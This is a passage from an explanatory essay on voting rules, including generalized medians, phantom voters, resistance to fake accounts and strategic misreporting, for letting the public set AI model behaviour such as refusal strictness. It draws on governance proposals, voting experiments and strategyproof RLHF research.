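A vote might also lend public authority to what is still a company decision. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, makes a similar complaint about the constitution Anthropic wrote to govern how its Claude models behave. It argues that the document puts Anthropic above everyone else, and that its thoroughness makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. The same objection would apply if the company chose the grading curve, because it would then decide how many public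 votes it takes to change the outcome.

The article would leave the most serious questions, such as whether AI should identify bombing targets, to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics. A legislature or regulator can represent people who never use a model but are endangered by a lax one. Legislatures also have experience with required majorities, as in Nebraska's property tax rules. The main objection is that many people don't trust them with this. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent, but that confidence in both the federal government and technology executives has collapsed. In one survey he cites, people trusted independent experts more than either. A national body also has no mandate from a model's users in other countries.

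A randomly selected panel would have neither the company's interests nor the politicians' reputation. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three model constitutions from entries by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures. Companies could ignore the council's choices but would then lose access to federal contracts. Choosing among a few published grading curves would be a much smaller task for such a panel.

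A panel of 100 can still misrepresent the public by chance. If 45% of people favour the stricter of two curves, a random panel will contain a majority for it about 13% of the time. The larger worry is who prepares the panel. In Frazier's proposal, experts from government and industry compile the training materials, and a federal agency analyses the entries. If a panel chose the phantoms, whoever drew up the shortlist of curves would hold much of the power the panel was meant to take from them.

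Panels also exclude nearly everyone. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, in which equality, mass participation and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. A panel sacrifices mass participation for equality and careful deliberation. Combining it with a median vote would restore some participation, because the panel would set the curve and the whole public would vote.

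Another option is to adopt a formula in advance for placing the phantoms. Requiring proportionality, for example, leaves only the linear median, and the formula that Jennings and colleagues derived for squared loss gives a single curve for any usable forecast. The designer then has no discretion over individual phantoms, and people can debate the principle without knowing whom it will favour.

Someone still has to choose the principle, and the quality of the formula's result depends on its inputs. For the five voters, the squared-loss formula gives 40 with a uniform forecast and 30 with a permissive one, so whoever controls the forecast can change the result. A formula may also become outdated as models grow more capable. Frazier's proposal addresses a similar problem by letting the federal agency reconvene the council if new capabilities make a constitution inadequate.

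### Letting the voters choose the rule

The remaining candidates are the voters themselves. They have the best claim to decide, since they are the ones who will live under the rule. If they know one another's peaks, however, they can work out what each rule would give and vote accordingly:

| Rule | Result | Voters who like it best of the three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain median | 30 | 10, 20 and 30 |
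| Linear median | 40 | nobody |
| Four votes to loosen | 70 | 70 and 90 |

Three of the five pick the plain median. The vote on the rule is effectively a vote on the setting, and the majority gets the value it would have got anyway.

Deciding by majority vote was itself a choice of rule. If the group instead uses the linear median to choose among the three results, three ballots are at 30 and two at 70. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the middle value is 40, so the linear median selects itself. If the group uses the rule that requires four votes to loosen, the result is 70, so that rule also selects itself.

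Every generalized median selects its own result again when that result is among the options. A voter whose peak is above the result prefers it to anything lower, so their ballot stays at or above it. Likewise, ballots from voters with peaks below it stay at or below it, so the outcome is the same. Adding another vote on how to choose the rule for choosing rules wouldn't change the outcome either.

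The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1962, when they asked how a society chooses the rule for choosing its constitution. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000; final version 2004) quotes their question and shows what happens in yes-or-no votes when everyone knows which side they are on. If a change has enough supporters to pass, they see no reason to alter the number of votes required. If it has too few, they would like to lower that number, but they don't have the votes to do that either.

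A supermajority requirement is fragile when a smaller majority can change it. Barbera and Jackson give an example from California, where school bonds needed a two-thirds majority but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, a proposition to lower it to 55% passed with 53.4% of the vote. A requirement of four votes to loosen a model would be just as fragile if three votes could repeal it. The voters at 10, 20 and 30 would repeal it and then cut strictness from 70 to 30.

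### Choosing before anyone knows their peak

People who don't yet know their peaks can't judge a rule by whether it favours them. In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae conjectured that someone in this position has the best chance of getting their way under simple majority rule. Michael Taylor published a proof the same year.

An example with five people, each equally likely to support or oppose a stricter model, shows why. A simple majority always satisfies the larger side, and each person gets their way 69% of the time on average. This falls to 62.5% if tightening requires four votes, and to 53% if it requires all five.

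Barbera and Jackson show that people who are all equally cautious prefer a simple majority to a higher requirement. Even if each of five people has only a 1% chance of supporting a change, someone who learns that three of them support it should expect to be among the three, and so wants the larger side to win.

This argument counts how often people win, not how far the result is from their peaks when they lose. Applied to a scale, as a yes-or-no vote at each value, it seems to favour a 50% threshold everywhere, which is the plain median. Suppose instead that voters want to minimise a loss that grows with distance from their peaks. If all five expect their peaks to come from the same distribution, each expects one-fifth of the total loss, so they all want the rule with the lowest expected total. With a uniform forecast and squared loss, that rule is the linear median. This agreement requires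 the voters to share a view of how loss grows with distance.

The bigger difficulty is that people already have some idea of what they want. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, four people have a 1% chance of supporting a change and six have a 99% chance. The four want the change to require eight votes out of ten, and the six want it to require only four. Many people probably know whether they find today's chatbots too strict, so a developer would have to choose the phantoms before a controversy starts or for settings that don't exist yet.

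### Rules that would survive their own procedure

Barbera and Jackson look for voting rules that would last once in place. They call a rule *self-stable* if no other rule could win enough votes under it to replace it. For example, a rule that requires eight votes is self-stable if no other rule has eight people who prefer it. In the group of ten, requirements of seven and eight votes are both self-stable, because the six people who want an easier rule are too few to change either one.

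Some groups have no self-stable rule. Suppose five people have different chances of supporting a change, and three of them want changes to require two votes, one wants three and one wants four. If the rule requires four votes, four people prefer three and can adopt it. Three people can then lower the requirement to two. But once two votes are enough, the other two people can raise it back to three, so the rule keeps switching between two and three.

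A separate rule for amendments can solve this. Barbera and Jackson prove that a group will never replace simple majority rule if doing so requires unanimity. The more familiar two-thirds requirement for amendments can fail. For example, if 11 people in a group of 16 almost always want change and the other 5 almost never do, the 11 have enough votes to replace majority rule with a rule that makes change easier.

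For an AI setting, this suggests that a developer should make the grading curve harder to change than the setting itself. But strict amendment rules protect a bad curve as effectively as a good one, and the suggestion gives little help with choosing the original curve. Barbera and Jackson say they are not ranking constitutions by merit, and they don't model how a group arrives at its first one.

### One curve for many settings

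A developer could also ask people to choose one curve for many settings at once. Suppose the five voters face five settings, and they trade places so that each of them has each of the five peaks exactly once. The three rules give 30, 40 and 70 every time, and every voter has the same total loss:

| Rule | Each voter's total distance | Each voter's total squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain median | 130 | 5,700 |
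| Linear median | 140 | 4,800 |
| Four votes to loosen | 170 | 8,100 |

All five prefer the plain median if loss grows in proportion to distance, and the linear median if it grows with the square of distance. Strict and permissive voters no longer disagree, even though everyone knows all the peaks.

Bundling depends on people changing sides from one setting to the next. Someone who wants strict refusals on drug doses may also want strict filters and a low tolerance for risk, in which case bundling only repeats the original conflict. It works best for settings on which people's views are unrelated, but such settings may also involve very different harms. A curve that makes it difficult to loosen a setting might suit questions about pathogens but be a poor choice for swearing.

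### Does the plain median need less justification?

The plain median is the strongest candidate for the default. It needs no forecast or target, and it gives the same result whether people vote on strictness or on permissiveness. It also doesn't depend on the choice of units. The rules that share this advantage all pick the ballot at a fixed rank, and when the number of voters is odd, only the middle rank treats both directions alike. Any other rule must favour one direction or depend on the spacing of the scale.

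Treating both directions alike is still a choice, and it can be a bad one when one kind of error does more harm. With five voters, the plain median minimises total loss only if each point of excessive laxity does between two-thirds and one and a half times as much harm as each point of excessive strictness. In a large electorate with widely spread opinions, the two harms must be almost equal. If laxity is three times as bad, the best result is the ballot that three-quarters of voters are at or below. A developer who uses the plain median because it seems neutral is acting as if the two errors were about equally bad.

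Tilting the rule risks counting the same concern twice. A voter who fears misuse has probably already asked for a strict model. If the developer then adds phantoms at 100 because misuse is dangerous, that fear affects the result through both the ballots and the phantoms. The case for a tilt is much stronger when the harm falls on people who can't vote, since the ballots may not reflect their interests. The plain median is therefore a sensible starting point, and a designer should depart from it only with evidence of a harm that the voters have left out.

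### What developers have let the public decide

AI developers have asked the public for its views but have decided themselves how to combine the answers. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to up to 20 sensitive prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI had selected the prompts and responses. Its researchers and models proposed changes where participants disagreed with the Model Spec, and an internal review adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. Proposals concerning rules with more authority were less likely to be adopted.

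OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants and that a process with many automated parts might not offer enough legitimacy.

In the same study, participants rated statements about what a good answer should do, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could also write and rate their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) combined these ratings into scores for a model's answers. It multiplied each statement's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then added up the results for the statements that an answer satisfied.

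That formula matters because each participant's statement was rated only by the person who wrote it. Suppose 16 people give one of the researchers' statements an average of 5, and one participant gives their own statement an 8. The researchers' statement scores 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2, and the participant's scores 8. If the formula ignored the number of raters, the participant's statement would score higher. The participants had no say in the formula. Hitzig and colleagues say that other ways of aggregating would lead to different scores, and they released the data partly so that others could try them.

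Surveys give people even less control. Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and found that 64% feared job losses. The findings may influence the company's thinking, but respondents did not vote on any setting. Anthropic's earlier *Collective Constitutional AI* experiment did include voting. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped to draft a constitution and could propose principles and vote on them. The organisers then consolidated the submissions into a document, and Anthropic trained a model on it.

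Developers sometimes change the voting rule while preparing their data. Halpern and colleagues note that when several people compare the same two answers, many developers keep only the majority's preference. In an idealised setting, this changes the rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Few people outside the company would recognise this step as a decision about whose views count.

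Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are more open about this power. They study a system that drafts statements of common ground, predicts how each participant would rank them, and picks a winner by simulating an election. They say designers could adjust the method of counting, for instance to amplify minority voices.

They also mention a formula that the public helped to shape. The way the United States allocated kidneys for transplant had drawn objections, and patients, doctors and others took part in many rounds of consultation on a replacement. Both doctors and patient groups praised the new algorithm, which weighs ten variables, but the process took 20 years.

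## What could make people misreport anyway?

Nobody can gain by misreporting under a generalized median rule, whoever chooses the phantoms. This guarantee assumes that every voter has single-peaked preferences and casts only one ballot, and that each vote is held independently of any others. Real votes may violate any of these assumptions. Even when they all hold, people may not realise that honesty is their best choice.

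### Honest ballots in the laboratory

In *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) put 135 University of Cyprus students into new groups of five for each of about 80 rounds. Each group chose a whole number from 1 to 100. Every student had an assigned favourite number and earned 100 points minus the distance between that number and the group's choice. Students could see one another's favourites and watch the ballots change until time ran out.

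A third of the students voted under averaging and a third under the median. The rest used the *Olympic mean*, which drops the highest and lowest ballots and averages the other three. The table shows the average distance between students' ballots and their favourites.

| Rule | All voters | Middle voter | Voters next to the middle | Outermost voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 20.3 | 17.0 | 22.5 | 18.7 |
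| Olympic mean | 19.5 | 14.3 | 23.6 | 16.8 |
| Median | 12.5 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 18.6 |

Under the median, the middle voters reported almost honestly. The outermost voters misreported about as much as they did under averaging, but this rarely affected the result, which was on average only 2.3 points from the middle voter's favourite.

Some sports use the Olympic mean, which drops the highest and lowest ballots and averages the rest, to stop one judge from swinging a score. Louis and colleagues prove that dropping extreme ballots doesn't remove the incentive to cast them unless the rule drops all but the middle one. For the five voters at 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, the honest Olympic mean is 40. If the lower three report 0 and the other two report 100, the rule averages 0, 0 and 100, which gives 33. The generalized median with phantoms at 0, 33, 67 and 100 gives the same result. In the experiment,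 participants did not report significantly more honestly under the Olympic mean than under averaging.

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, found that few people voted honestly even under a form of the median. Their 120 participants, also in groups of five, divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half used averaging, and half used a *normalized median*, which takes the median amount for each project and then scales the three amounts to add up to 100. Only 19% of ballots under the normalized median exactly matched the voter's favourite division, compared with 6% under averaging. Participants quickly learned to exaggerate under averaging. When they didn't know one another's favourites, the share of honest ballots fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

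Many of the dishonest ballots under the normalized median did not hurt the people who cast them. About 60% of all ballots under that rule were best replies to honest voting by everyone else, because voters often had several equally good ballots. Voters who could decide the result were honest more often than the others (42% compared with 19% when everyone knew all the favourites). Some participants said in a questionnaire that they had "tried to irritate the others".

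The remaining 40% of ballots were not best replies, and misreports like these can be harmful. Under the normalized median, only 14% of votes gave exactly the result that honest ballots would have produced. Participants still earned more per round than under averaging, about 39 units compared with 33. Because the normalized median is not fully strategyproof, this experiment tests truthful rules less directly than the Cyprus experiment does.

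In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) tested whether people reveal or exaggerate their assigned preferences when a group averages its votes on the quantity of a public good. Puppe and Rollmann consider their later findings consistent with that work. In their experiment, many people exaggerated when they could easily see which extreme would help them.

The Cyprus results suggest that a median vote can give a good outcome even if many ballots are false, but those ballots are a poor survey of opinion. A company that wants to publish what its users think should ask them separately and make clear that the answers won't affect the setting.

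A developer could also tell voters that honesty can't hurt them and let them try out different ballots on the results of an old vote. It is unclear how much this would help, because neither experiment compared different explanations of the rule.

### Lies that are easy to spot

A voter who can't guess how others will vote can still compare the possible results of each ballot. Based on this idea, the economists Troyan and Morrill (2020) called a profitable lie *obvious* if its best possible result is better than the best from voting honestly, or if its worst possible result is better than the worst from voting honestly. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2022) applies this definition to rules that use only people's favourites.

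Averaging allows obvious lies, whose benefit a voter can see without knowing anything about the other ballots. With five voters, an honest ballot of 70 can lead to any average from 14 to 94, and a ballot of 100 to any average from 20 to 100. If the voter at 70 dislikes errors in both directions equally, exaggerating to 100 improves their worst case from 14 to 20.

Under the plain median, any value on the scale can win whatever a voter reports, because the other four voters could all agree on it. A voter who looks only at the range of possible results therefore has no reason to prefer either an honest or a false ballot. This may partly explain why so many people in the experiments cast false ballots that gained them nothing.

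### Fake accounts

The proof that a median vote rewards honesty assumes that each person has one ballot. If the voter at 90 opens two more accounts and votes 90 with each, the seven ballots are 10, 20, 30, 70, 90, 90 and 90, and the median rises from 30 to 70. The effect depends on where the phantoms are:

| Rule | Honest result | Result with two extra ballots at 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain median | 30 | 70 |
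| Linear median | 40 | 57 |
| 80% support needed to loosen | 70 | 90 |
| All phantoms at 50 | 50 | 50 |

Only the target rule, with all its phantoms at 50, gives the same result as before. In 2011, Taiki Todo, Atsushi Iwasaki and Makoto Yokoo characterised the rules for choosing a point on a line that resist fake accounts. Of these, only target rules are also efficient and anonymous.

Suppose an efficient, anonymous and strategyproof rule gives 50 when one person votes 0 and another votes 100. Then another ballot at 100 is added.

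- If the result rose, the person who wants 100 would gain by adding that ballot from a fake account.
- If the result fell, the person who wants 0 would gain by adding it.

The result must therefore stay at 50. Adding a ballot at 0, or any further ballots at either end, also leaves it at 50. So the result is 50 whenever all the ballots are at 0 or 100, with at least one at each end. Those results are the rule's phantoms, so every phantom is at 50, however many people vote.

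Target rules resist fake accounts because extra ballots can only move the result closer to the target. The result differs from the target only when every voter's peak is on the same side of it, and then moving the result closer to the target makes it worse for all of them.

But a target rule hardly ever responds to a large vote, so whoever chooses the target in effect chooses the result. A developer who wants the public to have a real say has to prevent fake accounts instead of relying on the rule to limit their effect.

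The number of fake accounts an attacker needs gives some idea of how thorough the checks must be. Suppose 1,000 people have each of the five peaks, so 40% of the electorate wants at least 70. Moving the plain median from 30 to 70 then takes just over 1,000 fake ballots, or 20% of the electorate. If 49% of real voters wanted at least 70, an attacker would need only slightly more than 2%. The linear median has no such safety margin, but it moves more gradually. If an attacker added fake ballots equal to 5% of the electorate, all voting for 100, the linear median would rise from 40 to about 43.

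Checking identities is the most direct fix for fake accounts. A developer could also invite a random sample of people to vote, but it would have to draw the sample from a list of verified people. A random sample of user accounts would contain, on average, the same share of fakes as all accounts do.

### When the middle is the worst option

The proof also assumes single-peaked preferences, which the voter at 10 might not have. Suppose they run a clinic's advice line and would most like a model that answers nearly every question. Their second choice would be one that refuses nearly everything, so that staff know to handle the questions themselves. Their last choice would be one that answers some questions and refuses similar ones.

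The voter whose favorite setting is 10 prefers 70 to 30. If they vote honestly, the ballots are 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, and the median is 30. If they report 70 instead, the ballots become 20, 30, 70, 70 and 90, and the median rises to 70. Lying gets this voter a result they prefer, and it makes the model much stricter even though three of the five voters like a setting of 30 or lower best.

A different choice of phantoms can't solve this in general. Someone has *single-dipped* preferences if they have a least favourite value and, on each side of it, prefer values further away. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz, 2024) cites earlier proofs that if any voter may have either single-peaked or single-dipped preferences, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility returns and leaves only dictatorship.

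The designer can avoid this problem by already knowing whether each person's preferences have a peak or a dip. Every strategyproof rule then works in two steps. People with peaks vote first, which leaves either one result or two neighbouring ones. If two are left, the people with dips help to choose between them.

For example, suppose a company lets its business customers vote on the four filter positions, and four of the customers have peaks. If two of them want "block few" or less and the other two want "block some" or more, the first step leaves "block few" and "block some", and the customers with dips choose between them by majority vote. Otherwise, the four customers with peaks choose the position alone.

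This works only if there are gaps between the possible results. On a continuous scale where every value can win, no two values are neighbours, so the people with dips have no influence. The developer also has to know who belongs to which group, and it can't rely on asking, because people could lie about that too.

A developer that can't rule out unusual preferences can still avoid rules that give voters an obvious way to gain by lying. Arribillaga and Bonifacio show which median rules avoid this when voters may rank the values in any order. With the usual *n* − 1 phantoms, the lowest phantom must be within one step of the bottom of the scale and the highest within one step of the top. The plain median meets this condition when there are three or more voters.

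The linear median with five voters fails the test on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, because its lowest phantom is at 20. A voter who most wants 0 and least wants 10 can report 20 to guarantee that the result won't be 10. With 100 or more voters, the linear median passes because its lowest and highest phantoms are close enough to the ends of the scale.

Target rules fail on any scale with more than three values, because one target can't be within a step of both ends. With all phantoms at 50, a single voter can force a result of 50 by voting for it. So a developer can't choose phantoms that protect against both fake accounts and obvious lies by people with unusual preferences. Since it can verify identities but not preferences, it has a good reason to handle fake accounts outside the rule.

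Groups have more opportunities for obvious lies than individuals do, because several people acting together can rule out more results. Arribillaga and colleagues calculate how large a group can be without having an obvious lie under each rule, if people may rank the values in any order. With an odd number of voters, the plain median has no obvious lies for any group smaller than a majority. For the linear median with 1,000 voters and a scale of whole numbers, their formula gives a limit of only ten people.

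A better fix may be to change what people vote on. The advice line's problem is that a moderately strict model is unpredictable. If the model instead refused whole topics consistently, and the setting determined how many, the same voter might find 30 better than 70. Before the vote, a developer could ask a sample of people to compare a few pairs of values and check whether their answers fit a single peak.

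### Phantoms placed with earlier ballots

A developer that holds a vote every year may want to use last year's ballots to make the forecast of opinion that the formula for squared loss needs. People who know this can misreport this year to influence next year's phantoms.

Suppose the company uses the plain median this year. Next year it will place one phantom at 0, two at the average of this year's ballots, and one at 100. If the five voters are honest and keep the same peaks, the result is 30 this year and 44 next year.

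| This year's ballots | This year's result | Next year's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 20, 30, 70, 90 | 30 | 44 |
| 10, 20, 30, 70, 100 | 30 | 46 |
| 10, 20, 30, 100, 100 | 30 | 52 |
| 0, 0, 30, 100, 100 | 30 | 46 |

The voter at 90 can report 100 without changing this year's result, and doing so raises next year's by 2 points. The voters at 10, 20 and 70 can also exaggerate without changing this year's result. Only the voter at 30 faces a difficult choice. If the other four all report 0 or 100, reporting 0 would lower next year's result from 46 to 40, but also this year's from 30 to 0.

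The company has brought back the incentive to exaggerate that averaging creates, except that exaggerating now affects the result a year later. The incentive may be stronger than before, because most voters can exaggerate without making the current result worse for themselves. In the Cyprus experiment, the outermost voters voted about 19 points away from their favourites even though they had nothing to gain, which suggests that old ballots would be poor data even if nobody thought ahead. People whose feedback to a developer shapes a later model may have a similar reason to exaggerate.

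Taking the forecast from a random sample of voters doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, because the people in the sample also care about next year's setting. The most reliable solution is to set the phantoms in advance for several votes. A developer could also use evidence that doesn't come from the voters, such as tests of how often refusals block harmless requests.

It is much safer for the company to learn from last year's *result*, by placing some phantoms there, than from the average of last year's ballots. Suppose this year's median is 30, and next year's phantoms will be at 0, 30, 30 and 100. A lie this year can only leave the median unchanged or move it further from the liar's peak. Next year's result will be this year's median or, if that falls outside the limits set by next year's ballots and the other two phantoms, the nearest limit. If a lie moves this year's median, next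 year's result therefore moves in the same direction or stays where it is, so the lie doesn't help next year either.

This argument holds only if the voter's peak stays the same and other people's later ballots don't depend on this year's result. Someone who expects to want a stricter model next year might vote for one now. If loosening is harder than tightening, the rule can also keep a strict setting in place after the temporary alarm that led to it has passed.

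### Several settings at once

A developer could hold separate median votes on refusal strictness and on the strength of a content filter. People gain nothing by misreporting if each person's best value for one setting doesn't depend on the other. Jia notes that separate medians are also strategyproof if each person's loss is the straight-line distance between the result and their favourite combination.

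But people may see the two settings as substitutes. Suppose the voter whose peak for strictness is 20 chose that value because they expected a filter strength of 80. If the filter vote sets a strength of only 30, they may want a strictness of 70 to make up for it. With the other ballots at 10, 30, 70 and 90, voting 70 instead of 20 raises the median strictness from 30 to 70. Their best ballot on strictness therefore depends on the filter strength they expect.

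Holding the filter vote first and publishing the result would solve the problem for the strictness vote, because everyone would know which filter they were getting. But people could still misreport their preferences in the filter vote, for example by supporting a weak filter only because they expect it to persuade others to vote for more refusals.

If people mostly care about the combined level of protection, the developer could let them vote on that directly and let its engineers divide it between the filter and the model. A more sophisticated rule for choosing both settings together is unlikely to help. Jia describes a theorem by Kim Border and James Jordan that covers people who share a favourite combination but care about the settings to different degrees. In that case, any rule that is strategyproof and respects unanimous votes must consist of a separate phantom-voter rule for each setting.

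A developer may also ask the public a list of yes-or-no questions, such as which of ten topics the model should discuss. Arribillaga and Bonifacio consider rules that approve each item if it gets a required number of votes. People have no reason to lie under these rules if they judge each item separately. Lying can help those who care about combinations of items, but there are no obvious lies as long as every item needs at least two votes but not a unanimous vote. A rule that lets one person approve or block an item does allow obvious lies. Arribillaga and colleagues find that a simple majority for each item gives the best protection against obvious lies by groups.

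Settings that share a fixed total cause a different problem. A developer might ask people to divide a safety-testing budget among three dangers, and Puppe and Rollmann give an example that shows how this can go wrong. Five voters want to split 100 units as follows:

| Voter | First amount | Second amount | Third amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
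| 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |

The medians are 10, 10 and 60, which add up to 80. Scaling them up to total 100 gives 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If voter 1 instead reports 35, 35 and 30, the medians are 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to 20, 20 and 60, exactly what voter 1 wanted. None of the participants in voter 1's position found this lie, so a small public vote might be unaffected by it, but a campaign with a computer could find it easily.

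Freeman and colleagues found truthful rules for budgets with more than two projects. The rules move the phantoms for all the projects together until the medians add up to the full budget. Freeman and colleagues assume that each voter cares only about how much of the money is spent differently from how that voter would spend it.

Separate votes also allow groups to trade, even when no single person can gain by lying. Suppose three voters have these peaks:

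| Voter | Refusal strictness | Filter strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| Median | 40 | 40 |

A is happy with the filter but wants a stricter model, and B wants the reverse. They agree that A will report 60 for the filter and B will report 60 for strictness. Both medians then rise to 60. If loss is straight-line distance, A and B each end up 28 points from their favourite combination instead of 40. The deal leaves C worse off, 57 points away instead of 28.

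A secret ballot makes this kind of deal hard to enforce. If B keeps the promise but A votes honestly, strictness rises to 60 while the filter stays at 40, and the result is only 20 points from A's favourite combination. B has the same temptation, and neither can check how the other voted.

Secrecy gives less protection against large campaigns. A single supporter's ballot almost never changes a median, so supporters lose very little by following a published list of recommended values. Two campaigns could trade support, each telling its supporters to back the other's demand. Holding the votes several months apart would make that harder, because the campaign that got its way first would have little reason to return the support.

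## What have studies of AI systems found about medians?

Most research on medians in AI concerns models that learn from people's choices, not votes on a single setting. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer estimates how much weight each person gives to features such as caution or detail. Combining those weights is in effect a vote on many numbers at once, so results about votes on one number don't automatically apply.

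### How one labeller can mislead training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who compare answers and want to influence the finished model. It proves that two recent methods for training a model on feedback from labellers with different values reward lying. One method maximises the labellers' total value, and the other protects the worst-off labeller.

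Suppose the method maximises total value, one labeller cares only about caution, and another cares only about detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on caution and 0 on detail. If both labellers are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike detail as much as the second likes it, their weights on detail cancel out. B then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, so the first labeller gets the more cautious answer by lying.

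Labellers can tell this kind of lie even if they only pick the better of two answers. The standard model of such choices assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more. Under this model, someone who values one answer 1 unit above another picks it 73% of the time, and 98% of the time if the gap is 4 units. A labeller can therefore exaggerate by choosing more consistently than their real preferences warrant.

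In the worst case, one labeller who lies can destroy nearly all the value of the model. Suppose four labellers each give usefulness a weight of 1, and the method accepts weights of up to 4. Answer A is useful. Answer B offers a tiny amount of something that only a fifth labeller wants, and a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the fifth labeller claims a weight of 4 on that third feature, B narrowly beats A, although A is worth about 4 to the group and B about 0.01. The lie works only because one person can claim a preference as strong as the other four's real preferences combined, so it would fail if the method capped weights at 1.

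### The price of a truthful method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total value. Their proof uses a single prompt with a list of possible answers, which labellers may rank in any order. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only strategyproof rules in this setting are dictatorships and rules that always choose between the same two answers.

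For example, suppose the dictator values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while four other labellers value A at 0 and B at 1. The dictator picks A, which is worth 1 in total, although B is worth 4.99. Picking the dictator at random doesn't fix this. If all five labellers have different favourites but share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them, a random dictator's pick is worth about 1 in total, while the shared second choice is worth 4.95.

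This result does not carry over to a vote on one number, because single-peaked preferences rule out most of the rankings that the proof needs. Suppose each voter's value is 100 minus the distance between the result and their peak. The plain median is then strategyproof and gives the highest possible total value. If everyone likes some number nearly as much as their favourite, that number must be close to every peak, and so must the median.

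If loss grows with the square of distance, the plain median is no longer optimal, but its total loss is at most twice the minimum for any number of voters, because a median is always within one standard deviation of the average. The 55% limit that Jia gives for several settings doesn't grow with the number of voters either. All these comparisons assume that a given distance causes the same loss for every voter.

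### A median of estimated weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a training method that they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's actual choices most probable. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from their own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the labeller's true weights. The region shrinks as the labeller makes more comparisons.
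3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible pick gives a set of possible medians.
4. Rate each way the model could behave by its value under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Train the model to behave in the way with the highest rating.

The method assumes that people's values are weighted sums of known features, and that the developer can change how much of each feature the model's answers have without affecting the others. With unlimited data, the best model's answers have as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight, and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. In effect, the labellers hold a majority vote on "more" or "less" for each feature, and no labeller gains by voting against their own preference.

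A labeller in this model can't want a moderate amount of a feature, so the model doesn't directly fit someone whose peak for refusal strictness is 30. One fix is to treat strictness and its square as two features. If a voter's loss is the squared distance from their peak, their weight on strictness is twice their peak, and their weight on its square is −1. Five voters with peaks at 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90 then have weights of 20, 40, 60, 140 and 180 on strictness. The median weights are 60 and −1, which make the best strictness 30, the same as in a plain median vote.

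But strictness and its square can't vary independently, so the method can reward lying if people's losses grow at different rates. Here are three voters, with the third shown both honest and lying:

| Voter's peak | Reported rate of loss | Weight on strictness | Weight on its square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1 | 60 | −1 |
| 10 | 3 | 60 | −3 |
| 90 (honest) | 2 | 360 | −2 |
| 90 (lying) | 0.5 | 90 | −0.5 |

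If all three are honest, the medians are 60 and −2, which gives a strictness of 15. If the voter at 90 pretends to care less, the medians are 60 and −1, and strictness rises to 30. A direct median vote on strictness would also give 30, and nobody would have a reason to lie. For a single setting, asking people for their peaks is therefore safer than inferring weights from their comparisons.

Even when the method's assumptions hold, its guarantee is only approximate. With limited data, an estimation error can turn a positive weight negative, and a labeller may then gain by lying. Apart from logarithmic factors, the most a labeller can gain is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The limit is also higher if the comparisons give the developer little information about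 some of the ways the model could behave, because a lie could lead to any of them.

The model's average value per labeller can fall short of the best possible by an amount on the order of √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*). The second term grows with the number of labellers. To keep it constant, a developer that doubles the number of labellers needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

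The first term, which shrinks as labellers join, is less secure because it depends on the median weight in a large group being close to the average. This is true if opinion is roughly symmetric, but not in general. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it a weight of −4. The average weight is −1 and the median is 1, however many people take part. The method then gives the model as much as possible of a feature that does more harm than good. The proof assumes only that extreme weights are rare, which doesn't rule out this case.

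### When one group outnumbers another

An older line of work started with the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose between two possible outcomes of a self-driving car accident. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed estimating how much weight each participant gave to features of the accidents, then averaging those weights across participants. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how this averaging would affect a minority.

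Their model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. Each person's weights form an arrow of fixed length, and only the direction of the average arrow matters. If everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. For a minority of 40%, the model gives these results:

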